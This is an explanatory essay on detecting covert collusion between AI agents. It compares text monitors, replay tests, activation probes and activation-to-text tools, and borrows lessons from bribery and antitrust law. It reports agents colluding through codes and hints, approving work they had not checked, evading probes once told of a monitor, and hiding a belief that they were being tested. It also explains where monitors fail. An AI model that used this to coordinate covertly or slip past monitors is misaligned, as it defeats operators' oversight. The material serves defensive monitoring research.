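If the hint is private, the gap can be large. The colleague who remembers Leeds might predict with 90% accuracy which proposals his friend will oppose, while an equally intelligent stranger manages 55%. The two tests should therefore give these results, assuming that the overseer asks the right question and the outsider lacks the private background:

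| How the agents coordinate | Steganographic gap | Replay score |
|---|---|---|
| Private code in the wording | Large | Large |
| Private hint | Large | Zero |
| Public hint | Near zero | Zero |
| Shared incentives and no message | Zero | Zero |

If an overseer used both tests, a large gap with a replay score of zero would suggest that the secret is in the message's meaning rather than its wording. But the result would be the same if the partner understood a code and didn't act on it.

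The experiment by Dineen and colleagues gives an idea of how large the gap can be. Removing the receiver's memory cut its accuracy from 98.8% to 26.2%, barely above guessing. If we treat the receiver without a memory as the outsider, the gap is about 73 percentage points and the normalised gap is 0.98. The signals in that experiment were mostly codes, so a similar experiment with private hints would be a useful next step.

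### Finding an outsider that is really outside

An overseer can easily delete an agent's private instructions and notes, but if the outsider is another copy of the model, it keeps any habits the pair share from training. The gap between the listener and the outsider will then be small, and the overseer may wrongly conclude that anyone could have read the message. Schroeder de Witt argues that an outside observer generally can't reproduce the conventions agents have learned, because training could have led them to many others that work equally well.

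A different model wouldn't share those habits, but it might also be worse at the task, so a gap can appear even when nothing is hidden. Denamganaï proposes using several outsiders: a copy of the partner's model, a copy that also gets a summary of the pair's past exchanges, and a model from another company. If the effect disappears when the copy gets the summary, the pair's history explains it. If the effect grows with the other company's model, the pair's shared training probably explains it. Denamganaï hasn't tried this yet, and the replay test would still detect only codes in the wording. An overseer could also use the same series of outsiders to measure the steganographic gap.

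Honest colleagues also share background, so even a well-measured gap doesn't prove collusion. The terse messages in the Hugging Face incident, for example, could have produced a large gap even if the agents had been doing what their operator wanted. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that the gap can't distinguish information that a sender hid on purpose from information that the outsider happens to miss.

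The overseer could investigate further by deleting the receiver's notes one at a time. If the receiver loses its advantage when a particular note is deleted, that note contains the background the message relied on. A person or another monitor can then read the note, which may turn out to be an ordinary abbreviation or an agreement to fix prices.

For public hints, comparing what the listeners do might be more useful than comparing what they understand. Both officers understand the driver, but only the corrupt one lets him go. An overseer could replay a conversation with and without the suspected hint and check whether it changes the partner's behaviour but not an outsider's. Denamganaï made a comparison of this kind only to check that the outsider was listening. A difference in behaviour wouldn't by itself prove there was a hint, because the partner and the outsider may have different instructions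 and rewards, which can lead them to act differently even on an honest message. The overseer would therefore need to run the same comparison on many innocent messages to learn how large a difference is normal.

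## Can a monitor read the intention inside the model?

Replaying a conversation can show that a remark changed what the listener did, but not what the speaker meant by it. A monitor that could detect an intention inside the speaking agent would have the kind of evidence that Peet's police officer lacks about an unfamiliar driver. The agent could then no longer defend itself by pointing to an innocent reading of its words.

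### How a probe works

If an agent picks a remark because of what it will imply, that aim must influence the choice, so it probably leaves some trace in the model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading and writing. Researchers build an activation probe to find such traces:

1. They have a model write many messages while colluding and many while behaving honestly.
2. They record the model's activations at a fixed point, such as the end of each message.
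3. They use logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to find a weight for each number, so that the weighted total tends to be high for colluders and low for honest agents.

If z is the list of activations for a new message and d is the list of weights, the probe's score is:

s = z · d = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but suppose there were only two, with weights of 0.8 and 0.6. A message with activations of 3 and 1 would score 3.0, and one with activations of 1 and 2 would score 2.0.

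This arithmetic takes very little compute, so a probe can check every message. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already use probes to catch people who misuse their models, but not misaligned models. However, a probe picks up any difference between its two sets of examples, and the most obvious difference may not be the intention to collude.

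### Combining scores from several agents

Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, used probes on groups of agents. Their benchmark, NARCBench, has three parts:

- **Core** has 50 scenarios in which a committee of four agents discusses two options and votes. In the collusion runs, two members have instructions to steer the vote towards the worse option, and a private channel in which to plan.
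- **Transfer** has six other kinds of task, including code review, stock trading and news writing.
- **Stego** is a blackjack game. One agent counts cards and uses table talk to tell a partner when to bet more, in a code that the two agree on privately before each game. Two honest agents play alongside them.

Rose and colleagues trained their probes only on Core, then tested them on the other two parts without retraining. They compared five ways of turning the agents' activations into a single score for the group:

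- Peak Suspicion takes the highest score of any agent.
- Deception Split subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest.
- The Asymmetry Probe combines the average score, Deception Split and two measures of how spread out the scores are.
- Sorted Concatenation ranks the agents by score and gives all their activations to another classifier.
- Activation Alignment ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' activations are to one another.

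If four agents score 2.9, 2.5, 0.4 and 0.2, Peak Suspicion is 2.9 and Deception Split is 2.7 − 0.3, or 2.4. If another group is honestly discussing a fraud case, everyone's scores might rise to 2.9, 2.7, 2.6 and 2.6. Peak Suspicion is still 2.9, but Deception Split falls to 0.2 because nobody stands out. But Deception Split assumes that exactly two of the four agents are colluding. No method was best for every model and task.

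Detection was nearly perfect on familiar tasks, with an AUROC of 1.00 for all four models on Core and 0.99 to 1.00 on blackjack using the best method for each model. AI monitors that read the table talk did much worse. When the team told Claude Sonnet 5 to look for suspicious behaviour, it flagged every game, including the honest ones, Cullen says in Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*

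The probes were less reliable on Transfer. With Llama 3.1 70B, the best method caught only 38% of colluding groups at a false-alarm rate of 1%. This figure is uncertain because Transfer has 36 honest runs. A single false alarm would put the false-alarm rate at nearly 3%.

Rose and colleagues also tested the probes on collusion that nobody had instructed. Pairs of agents had to check each other's work, but a software bug cut their messages short, so they couldn't check it properly. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved the work anyway. Three of the five methods identified these rounds no better than chance. Activation Alignment reached an AUROC of 0.64 and Sorted Concatenation 0.73. The agents' justifications and later reflections revealed collusion in only two of the 229 rounds. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may have shown poor judgement rather than an intention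 to collude.

### Can the probe see the result?

Mohsin and Rahman (2026) argue in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* that three pitfalls make collusion monitors look better than they are. They reran NARCBench's committee scenarios with three to eight Qwen3-14B agents and added several kinds of innocent group that resemble colluders. Their main test has 1,000 collusion attempts, of which 412 succeeded, and 1,900 innocent discussions.

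Scoring a discussion after the vote is a pitfall. Collusion counts as successful only if all the colluders vote for their chosen option, so the votes reveal it. A simple rule that flags any group in which somebody voted for that option has an AUROC of 0.990. Before the vote, the rule detects nothing, and the AUROC of two AI judges falls from 0.97 to 0.67. Mohsin and Rahman's remedy is to score every attempt before the vote, including those that later fail.

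### Does the probe detect a decision or an instruction?

A more serious pitfall is that a probe may detect what an agent has read rather than what it intends. In NARCBench, all the colluders had instructions to collude and none of the honest agents did, so a probe could get a perfect score by detecting the instructions alone. Similarly, an honest police officer who hears a hint about a bribe thinks of bribery just as a corrupt one does, so a device that detected such thoughts would flag both.

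Mohsin and Rahman added, as a control, agents that receive the same instruction as the colluders but refuse it. A probe trained the same way as NARCBench's couldn't distinguish these refusers from colluders, with an AUROC of 0.46. They also rebuilt AcMAS, another published detector, which looks for unusual activations, and it flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

They then trained a new, instruction-level probe with refusers among its innocent examples. It separated colluders from refusers perfectly and caught 86% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. But the refusers' instructions included an extra sentence telling them they had decided not to take part, and the probe could have been detecting that sentence.

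Mohsin and Rahman removed the instructions and private messages from the text and had the model process the same public messages again. The probe's AUROC for distinguishing colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. In similar tests with a code-review task and two other models, it fell to between 0.75 and 0.80. The probe may have lost some accuracy because it wasn't trained on activations from such text, but most of its success evidently came from the instructions.

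The probe's alarms also tracked the instructions. It flagged 59% of the groups whose colluders neither agreed to a plan nor voted for the chosen option. When Mohsin and Rahman ran it during the discussion, it usually raised the alarm in the round when the instruction arrived.

This weakens the evidence from the blackjack game too. The card counters had instructions to collude and the honest players didn't, so the near-perfect scores don't show that the probes detected the secret signals. To test that, someone would have to repeat the game with players that received the instructions but refused to collude.

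### Training a probe on free choices

A probe can't rely on the instruction if everyone has received it. Mohsin and Rahman therefore gave agents an instruction to collude but told them that the decision was theirs. Of these agents, 1,802 joined in and 560 refused. They trained a decision probe to separate the two groups and compared it with the instruction-level probe:

| AUROC for separating | Instruction-level probe | Decision probe |
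|---|---|---|
| Agents that chose to join from those that refused | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Colluders from refusers, instructions present | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colluders from refusers, instructions removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |

The 0.73 shows that the decision leaves some trace besides the instruction. But with the instructions and private messages removed, colluders and refusers differed only in their public messages, so the remaining signal must come from those, even if it is too subtle for most readers to notice.

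The decision probe was still a weak monitor. In the test on whole groups, with the instructions present, it caught 19% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Training it on more kinds of innocent agent raised this to 45%, while adding more examples of agents that chose to collude made no clear difference. Its worst false alarms came from agents that coordinated honestly in private, which suggests that it partly detects agreement in general.

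Mohsin and Rahman also tested goals that came from training. They trained one version of the model on colluders' replies, with the instructions removed, and another on honest agents' replies. The version trained on colluders' replies voted for the colluders' option 96% of the time, while the honest version never did. Although no instruction mentioned collusion, the instruction-level probe distinguished the two versions with an AUROC of 0.995, and the decision probe did so with 0.928. On messages written before any colluder had publicly argued for the chosen option, the AUROCs were 0.991 and 0.891.

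Neither probe was ready to use as an alarm, however. At the threshold set in the earlier tests, the instruction-level probe flagged every group with a trained-in goal, but also 21% of groups with the honestly trained version and 28% with the original model. The decision probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the groups it should have flagged. Instead of a goal, the probes may have detected some trace of the colluders' style that training left in the model.

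Mohsin and Rahman think the probes mostly detect that an agent has a goal of colluding and hasn't refused it. Erasing the instruction-level probe's direction from the colluders' activations reduced successful collusion from 41% of attempts to 26%, while erasing a random direction didn't reduce it. But adding the direction to refusers' activations didn't make them collude. The model therefore seems to use whatever the probe detects, but this doesn't seem to be enough to cause collusion.

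Agents may also behave differently if they know about the probe. When Mohsin and Rahman told agents that a monitor was checking their messages and internal states, the share of attempts caught fell from 87% to 71%, and to 55% when they also told colluders to avoid detection. False alarms also nearly disappeared, so lowering the threshold recovered much of the loss. An agent trained against a probe might be harder to catch, but Mohsin and Rahman leave that for future work.

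### When there is little in public to read

Probes often do much better than monitors that read text. In the committee test, the instruction-level probe caught 86% of attempts before the vote at a false-alarm rate of 1%, while the better AI judge caught 25%. Mohsin and Rahman's third pitfall is to conclude from such a gap that text monitors read badly. In 57% of attempts, no colluder publicly argued for the chosen option before the vote, so the judge had no such argument to detect.

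The design of the test helps to explain this silence. Colluders had instructions to avoid notice, and most could plan in a private channel. They also had little success when they kept quiet in public. Only 19% of successful attempts were silent, which implies that about 84% of the failed ones were. Mohsin and Rahman classed only 15% of attempts as never acted on, so in at least 70% of the silent attempts, colluders must have agreed to the plan in private or voted for the chosen option without arguing for it.

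Researchers can control for this pitfall by estimating how much the public messages could reveal. Mohsin and Rahman had another model label which option, if either, each message supported, then trained a classifier on every agent's position in every round. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the classifier caught 5% of all attempts and none of the silent ones. The instruction-level probe caught 77% of the silent attempts, largely because it could detect an instruction that text monitors were not given.

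The 5% isn't a true upper limit for text monitors, since the AI judge caught 25% and a simple word-count classifier caught 20%. Messages contain more than the positions that agents openly support. A remark that only raised doubts about the better option might have been labelled "neither", so some of the silent attempts could have contained hints, which Mohsin and Rahman didn't look for.

If the public messages contain no hint either, the operator needs other evidence, such as the agents' private messages, which would have revealed the plan in many of these cases.

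Whether an agent puts its collusion into words also varies greatly between tests. Mohsin and Rahman tested their probe on released records from a study of uninstructed collusion whose set-up Rose and colleagues copied. The probe did no better than guessing, but a word-count classifier reached an AUROC of 0.89 because the agents discussed the collusion openly in their messages. Rose and colleagues found almost no open admissions in their own runs, but they counted admissions only in the agents' justifications and later reflections.

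### Translating activations into text

A tool that describes activations in words might show a reviewer what an agent was hinting at, which a probe's score can't do. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents such a tool, built from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, turns the activations into a written description. The other, the reconstructor, tries to recreate the original activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the recreated activations are close to the originals.

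In pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Such an unspoken belief is close to what a monitor would look for behind a hint. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also supported such findings with other methods.

However, a description can help to recreate activations without explaining them. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a similar tool that Chalnev developed independently. Its descriptions could be used to pick the right activations out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes were better at classifying the same activations.

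*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that, at the start of the tool's training, both copies learn from activations paired with Claude's summaries of the preceding text. This could also push the descriptions towards what a conversation says, but a monitor looking for hints needs to know what the speaker left out.

The descriptions can also be false. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), they contain verifiably false claims about the text the model has read, and further training doesn't make such claims rarer. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about an awards ceremony that gives the date and names the host. A tool might report only that there was a ceremony, or it might confidently give the wrong date or host. A reviewer can check a date against the original text, but an intention the agent never wrote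 down is much harder to check.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a model that takes in another model's activations and a question about them, then answers in ordinary language. An overseer could use such an oracle to ask what an agent intended its partner to understand. But the training includes questions about the other model's instructions, so an oracle might have the same weakness as the collusion probes and report what an agent had read instead of what it had decided.

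Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that monitors may catch less by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning as the model does more of its thinking without writing it down. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic uses tools that translate a model's activations into text as the basis of some production monitors, but its interpretability team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

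### Who can look inside an agent?

All these methods need the activations an agent produces as it writes. Developers can access these for their own models, and so can anyone who runs an open-weight model. A company that uses someone else's closed model over the internet normally receives only the text.

As with replaying messages, this becomes a bigger obstacle when agents belong to different owners. Each company might be able to probe its own agent, but none could calculate Deception Split for the whole group. The companies could share their scores and keep the activations private, but the scores might not be comparable because researchers fit each probe to a particular model. Mohsin and Rahman found that even with the same model, a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate on one task produced a rate of 2.5% or 4% on another. An owner that profited from its agent's collusion would also have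 little reason to report an incriminating score.

Neither Rose and colleagues nor Mohsin and Rahman tested mainly implied messages. The blackjack players used codes, and most of the committee's colluders could plan in private. To train a probe to detect hints, researchers would need cases in which agents with the same instructions make the same remark, some as a hint and some innocently. Otherwise the probe might learn to detect suspicious topics rather than hints.

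A probe on the listener would also need training examples of listeners that understood the hint and ignored it, because an honest agent that recognises a hint may have much the same activations as one that intends to act on it.

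## When should a monitor act on a message that could be innocent?

Monitoring an agent's text or activations will rarely show for certain that a message contains a hint. The operator still has to choose a response, and how much evidence that requires depends on how harmful it would be to act on an innocent message or ignore a real hint.

### The cost of being wrong

In *The evolutionary social psychology of off-record indirect speech acts*, Pinker (2007) describes the two mistakes an honest officer can make after a hinted bribe: arresting an innocent driver, or letting a guilty one off with a ticket.

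A monitor can make the same two mistakes. Let p be the probability that a message is guilty, C the cost of acting against an innocent message, and M the cost of failing to act against a guilty one. Acting costs (1 − p)C on average, and doing nothing costs pM. The monitor should therefore act when:

pM > (1 − p)C

Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > C/(C + M)

If a false alarm is as bad as a miss, the monitor should act once guilt is more likely than innocence. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, a 1% probability of guilt is enough. If a false alarm is 99 times as bad as a miss, the monitor needs the 99% certainty that Lee and Pinker's honest officer demands.

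M, the harm from ignoring a real signal, should count only the harm that acting would prevent. If an agent has already passed on a password and its partner has used it, blocking the next message may prevent very little harm. C, the harm from acting on an innocent message, should include indirect effects, such as reviewers who stop reading carefully after too many false alarms. Both M and C depend on the response, so a hint can be too ambiguous to justify one response but still justify another.

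### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose that one exchange in 1,000 contains a covert signal, and a monitor flags 40% of those exchanges and 5% of innocent ones. Out of 100,000 exchanges, it flags 40 of the 100 that contain a signal and 4,995 of the 99,900 that are innocent, so only about 0.8% of its flags are correct. If it flags 1% of innocent exchanges instead, it raises 999 false alarms and about 3.85% of its flags are correct.

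Catching more of the guilty exchanges would help much less than lowering the false-alarm rate. If a monitor caught all 100 guilty exchanges but still had a 5% false-alarm rate, only 2% of the exchanges it flagged would be guilty.

The monitors that Mohsin and Rahman tested on committee discussions would have the same problem. The last column of this table assumes that one discussion in 1,000 is guilty:

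| Monitor | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better AI judge | 25% | 1% | 2.4% |
| Best decision probe | 45% | 1% | 4.3% |
| Instruction-level probe | 86% | 1% | 7.9% |
| Instruction-level probe, stricter threshold | 70% | 0.1% | 41% |

The stricter threshold lowers the instruction-level probe's detection rate by 16 percentage points but makes its flags about five times as reliable. The 0.1% false-alarm rate is imprecise because it comes from only four false alarms among 3,894 innocent discussions. The probe mostly detects that an agent received an instruction to collude, so it might do much worse on hints that agents drop without being told to.

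Nobody knows how often agents hint at misconduct in ordinary work. If one exchange in 100 contained such a hint, 7.5% of the original monitor's flags would be correct, compared with 0.08% if one in 10,000 did. An operator should therefore check whether a planned response makes sense across a wide range of rates.

### Adding up weak evidence

One cue is weak evidence of guilt, but several together can be strong evidence. If one exchange in 1,000 is guilty, the odds of guilt are 1 to 999. A cue that is twice as likely in a guilty exchange as in an innocent one doubles those odds to 2 to 999.

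Five independent cues of this kind raise the odds to 32 to 999, a probability of about 3%. Ten raise them to 1,024 to 999, or about 51%, and seventeen raise the probability above 99%.

Cues are independent if one doesn't make another more likely, both among innocent agents and among guilty ones. Real cues often share a cause. An agent that has picked up a vague writing style will produce many vague messages, and ten of them are little better evidence of its intentions than one. If ten cues come in five pairs that always occur together, the probability of guilt is 3% instead of 51%. If all ten reflect a single habit, it is 0.2%. A monitor that treated such cues as independent would badly overestimate the case against an innocent agent.

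Asking the same model about the same message ten times adds little evidence, because a model that misreads a remark once will probably misread it again. Different kinds of evidence are less likely to share an innocent cause. An odd remark, an unexplained change in the partner's behaviour and a gain for both agents make a stronger case than three odd remarks. Even these can have a common explanation, such as a deadline that makes agents terse and forces them to change their plans.

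The monitor also has to count the messages in which a cue is missing. Suppose a cue appears in 40% of guilty messages and 20% of innocent ones. An innocent agent that writes 100 messages will show it about 20 times. If the monitor counts only those 20 messages, it will double the odds of guilt each time and multiply them by about a million. But each of the 80 messages without the cue should lower the odds by a quarter, so overall the odds should fall more than 9,000-fold.

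All this favours monitors that keep a history. A monitor that judges each message separately might give each of ten exchanges a 0.2% chance of guilt and never raise an alarm. Mohsin and Rahman compared three ways of treating earlier scores: ignoring them, averaging them, and keeping a running total known as CUSUM. In its usual form, this total rises after suspicious messages and falls after innocent-looking ones, but never below zero, so a long honest record can't protect an agent that starts colluding later.

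Repeated checks also give a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. If each of 100 independent checks has a 1% chance of a false alarm, an innocent agent has a 63% chance of triggering at least one. Mohsin and Rahman avoided this by setting the threshold so that only a chosen share of honest discussions would trigger an alarm at any point. Their live alarm caught 93% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%, though it too relied mostly on detecting the instruction.

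Combining evidence from several agents was less useful in this test. Mohsin and Rahman tried a scan that considers every possible group of suspects and measures how far its average score exceeds everyone else's. With the instruction-level probe, the scan caught 76% of attempts, while using the highest score of any single agent caught 86%. One colluder's score was probably often high enough on its own to reveal the group. Hints might leave weaker traces in each agent, which would make combining the evidence more useful.

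### Responses that need less proof

An operator can do many things between ignoring a flag and shutting the agents down. The table uses invented figures for an operator who would lose $10,000 if two agents colluded successfully:

| Response | Cost if the agents are innocent (C) | Loss prevented if they are guilty (M) | Better than nothing above | Best option above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the agent to restate its meaning | $1 | $500 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
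| Review the exchange more closely | $20 | $5,000 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Limit messages to fixed fields | $200 | $7,000 | 3% | 8% |
| Separate the agents | $1,000 | $9,000 | 10% | 29% |
| Stop the project | $10,000 | $10,000 | 50% | 90% |

The last two columns differ because a response can be better than nothing but worse than a milder one. When a flag has a 51% chance of being right, stopping the project would save $200 on average, while separating the agents would save $4,100. A 0.8% chance would justify a closer review but nothing stronger. An operator can also combine responses, or start with a cheap one and use what it reveals to choose the next.

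Asking an agent to restate its meaning requires one more reply and causes a short delay. A guilty agent may offer the innocent reading, but the operator can send that reading to the partner instead of the original message and later check whether the agent's actions fit it. The partner may still guess what the agent first meant. Honest agents that have to spell everything out will also write longer messages and may drop useful nuances.

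Closer review takes staff time. With 100,000 exchanges a day and a 5% false-alarm rate, reviewers would have to read about 5,000 flags a day, which would take about 420 hours at five minutes each. A second monitor could screen the flags first. If it kept 90% of the correct flags and only 5% of the false ones, about 286 would remain, and 13% of those would be correct. This estimate assumes that the two monitors make different mistakes, which is less likely if they run on the same model.

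With fixed fields, the operator misses unexpected news. A form for reporting stock levels, for example, has no space to mention that the warehouse roof is leaking. The operator could add a free-text box that goes to a person instead of the other agent, but someone would have to read it.

Separating two agents prevents them from catching each other's errors and may lead them to duplicate work. A milder measure is to replace one agent with a fresh copy that has no memory of the pair's past exchanges. This removes any private background stored in that memory, but not habits from training. It also removes background that is useful to an honest pair. Neither measure stops agents that can coordinate without messages.

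Restricting communication can also provide evidence. If two sellers' agents lower their prices as soon as they can no longer write to each other, the operator has another reason to suspect them of collusion. But honest teams may also perform differently when they can't talk, so the operator would need to know how such teams usually react.

### How bribery law treats hints

American courts have long had to decide what a hint can prove. In the US Supreme Court case *Evans v. United States* (1992), Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote separately that an official and a payer need not state a corrupt bargain expressly, because otherwise people could defeat the law with "knowing winks and nods". He considered an implied demand criminal if the official intends it as a demand and the payer understands it as one.

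*United States v. Householder* (2025), a case in the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, involved a hint of this kind. A jury had found that Larry Householder, Speaker of the Ohio House of Representatives, conspired to take almost $60 million in return for a law bailing out a failing nuclear energy company. One of the company's lobbyists testified that, at a 2018 meeting, a colleague slid a $400,000 cheque across the table and said, "my clients care very much about our issue". Householder opened it and replied, "well, yes, they do." The colleague denied that they had reached an agreement at the meeting.

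The court upheld the conviction, holding that a bargain must be unambiguous to the official and the payer, but that prosecutors can prove it with circumstantial evidence. The two parties therefore can't escape conviction merely because an outsider would find their words ambiguous. The equivalent for a monitor would be to use everything it knows about the speaker and the listener to judge what they understood, rather than considering only how a stranger would read the message.

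The jury had much more evidence than the remark about the cheque. The lobbyist explained that he and his colleague had been trying to tie the money to the legislation. The two sides exchanged drafts of the law by hand to avoid leaving a trace. Once, $10 million arrived the day after the lobbyist texted that money was on its way. Politicians often meet lobbyists and receive donations from companies, so some of the evidence would have meant little by itself.

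Courts also try to protect honest donors. The US Constitution protects campaign donations, and many donors hope to influence a politician. The Sixth Circuit therefore requires proof that the official made a promise in exchange for the money. It agreed with Householder that the jury instructions on Ohio's bribery law were faulty because they allowed a conviction for improper influence alone, but it was sure the jury would have convicted him anyway. Operators similarly need to distinguish influence from an agreed exchange, because useful agents influence one another all the time.

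Courts have not settled how clear the promise must be. The New Republic's *Will the Supreme Court Make Bribery Even Easier?* explains that a 1991 ruling requires an "explicit" bargain when the alleged bribe is a campaign donation. Several appeals courts have held that a bargain can count as explicit even when words and actions only imply it. The politician P.G. Sittenfeld asked the Supreme Court to overturn his conviction, which he said lacked the required proof. According to the docket for *Sittenfeld v. United States* (2025), the justices set aside the judgment in April 2026 because of a pending motion to dismiss the charges, leaving the question open.

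### Public signals and parallel prices

Competition law faces a similar problem when rivals raise their prices together. They may have agreed to, or each may have followed the others. Faegre Drinker's *If It Takes Two to Tango, Do They Conspire?* (2007) explains that parallel conduct alone doesn't violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price-fixing agreements. This is true even if each company knew how the others were likely to respond.

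Plaintiffs need less evidence to start a lawsuit than to win it. The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2010) revived a case against the music company Sony BMG because the complaint contained enough facts to suggest an agreement. An operator can likewise investigate on evidence too weak to justify a penalty.

American regulators can also act against an offer to collude that nobody accepted. The Federal Trade Commission's *Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2006) describes a price war between Valassis and News America, the only two American publishers of the coupon booklets found in Sunday newspapers. According to the Commission, Valassis's chief executive used a conference call with financial analysts in July 2004 to offer News America a truce, in which Valassis would stop competing for its rival's customers and quote them $6 a page, well above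 the market price. If News America didn't reciprocate, the price war would resume.

The Commission found no proof that News America accepted the offer. But acceptance is hard to prove, and even a rejected offer can help rivals coordinate by revealing what one of them wants. The Commission also wanted to deter offers that could do harm and had no legitimate purpose. It rejected the public setting as a defence because accepting it would let companies collude openly.

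To show that the message was really for News America, the Commission looked at whether the analysts it was addressed to needed it. Valassis had never given analysts such details before, and the analysts neither needed the details nor reported them. A monitor could apply the same test to an agent's progress report. If the report contains precise information that is useful to another agent but not to the operator, the monitor has a reason to look more closely.

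The Commission was also wary of discouraging honest communication with investors. Valassis settled without admitting wrongdoing, and the proposed order barred it from inviting or joining such a scheme for 20 years. The order left the company free to publish anything securities law required. An operator could similarly promise not to penalise agents for required messages, such as safety reports, while still monitoring them.

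Competition regulators have used this approach. Cooley's *Analyst Calls* describes a settlement with the truck-rental company U-Haul, which the US Federal Trade Commission accused of using an analyst call to urge a competitor to raise prices. Van Bael & Bellis' *'Invitations To Collude' Targeted By US And EU Enforcement* describes how 14 container shipping companies promised the European Commission in 2016 that they would change how they announced price increases. Like fixed fields for AI agents, the promise restricted how the companies could communicate, even though the European Commission never concluded that they had reached an agreement.

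A European case about tyre makers began with automated monitoring. Cartel Damage Claims' *Fear of talking?* (2025) reports that the European Commission used software to screen hundreds of thousands of earnings calls, and that people then reviewed the results. In 2024 the Commission inspected Michelin's premises. Michelin said its executives' remarks about prices merely reflected inflation and its position as a premium brand. But some of the remarks discouraged price cuts while the cost of materials was falling, and the EU's General Court held that these could plausibly be signals to competitors.

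If an agent gives an innocent reason for a remark, a monitor can check whether the agent says similar things when that reason doesn't apply. The court treated Michelin's explanation this way. Inflation would explain talk of higher prices while costs were rising, but not while they were falling.

The court still required some evidence for each period under investigation. It annulled the inspection decision for the period before 16 January 2019 because the Commission lacked "serious enough indicia" for it, according to European Rubber Journal's *Michelin welcomes EU court ruling in antitrust case* (2025). It upheld the rest of the decision without deciding whether the calls were unlawful, as Freshfields' *No safe harbour* explains.

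### Where the comparison with AI agents breaks down

Investigators select the cases that reach court, so a defendant is much more likely to be guilty than a random person. A monitor that reads every message sees mostly innocent ones. Evidence strong enough to persuade a jury could therefore be far too weak to justify action by a monitor that has no other reason to suspect an agent.

A false alarm about an AI agent usually does less harm than a wrongful conviction, so an operator can act on less proof than a criminal court requires. But even a mild response can do a lot of harm in total if it affects thousands of honest agents every day.

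An operator also doesn't need to prove that two of its own agents reached an agreement. Competition law has to leave companies free to react to their rivals' prices, but an operator can change its agents' rewards or assign them different tasks because it dislikes the result. The operator loses this advantage when the agents belong to different companies.

Investigators of human conspiracies often depend on insiders. When a lobbyist in the Householder affair offered to pay off a man's debts in return for confidential information, the man refused, went to the FBI and documented their later conversations. Operators could give AI agents a way to report suspicious messages, though false reports would add to the reviewers' work. Unlike investigators of human conspiracies, operators can also rerun a conversation with one remark changed to see what effect the remark had.

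Deterrence may work very differently for AI agents than for companies. A company under a 20-year order can remember it and instruct its staff to follow it, but a new copy of an agent may know nothing about an earlier penalty. Penalizing the model in training for flagged messages would have a lasting effect, but it could also reward better-disguised hints, so it would be safer to use flags only to investigate and restrict agents.
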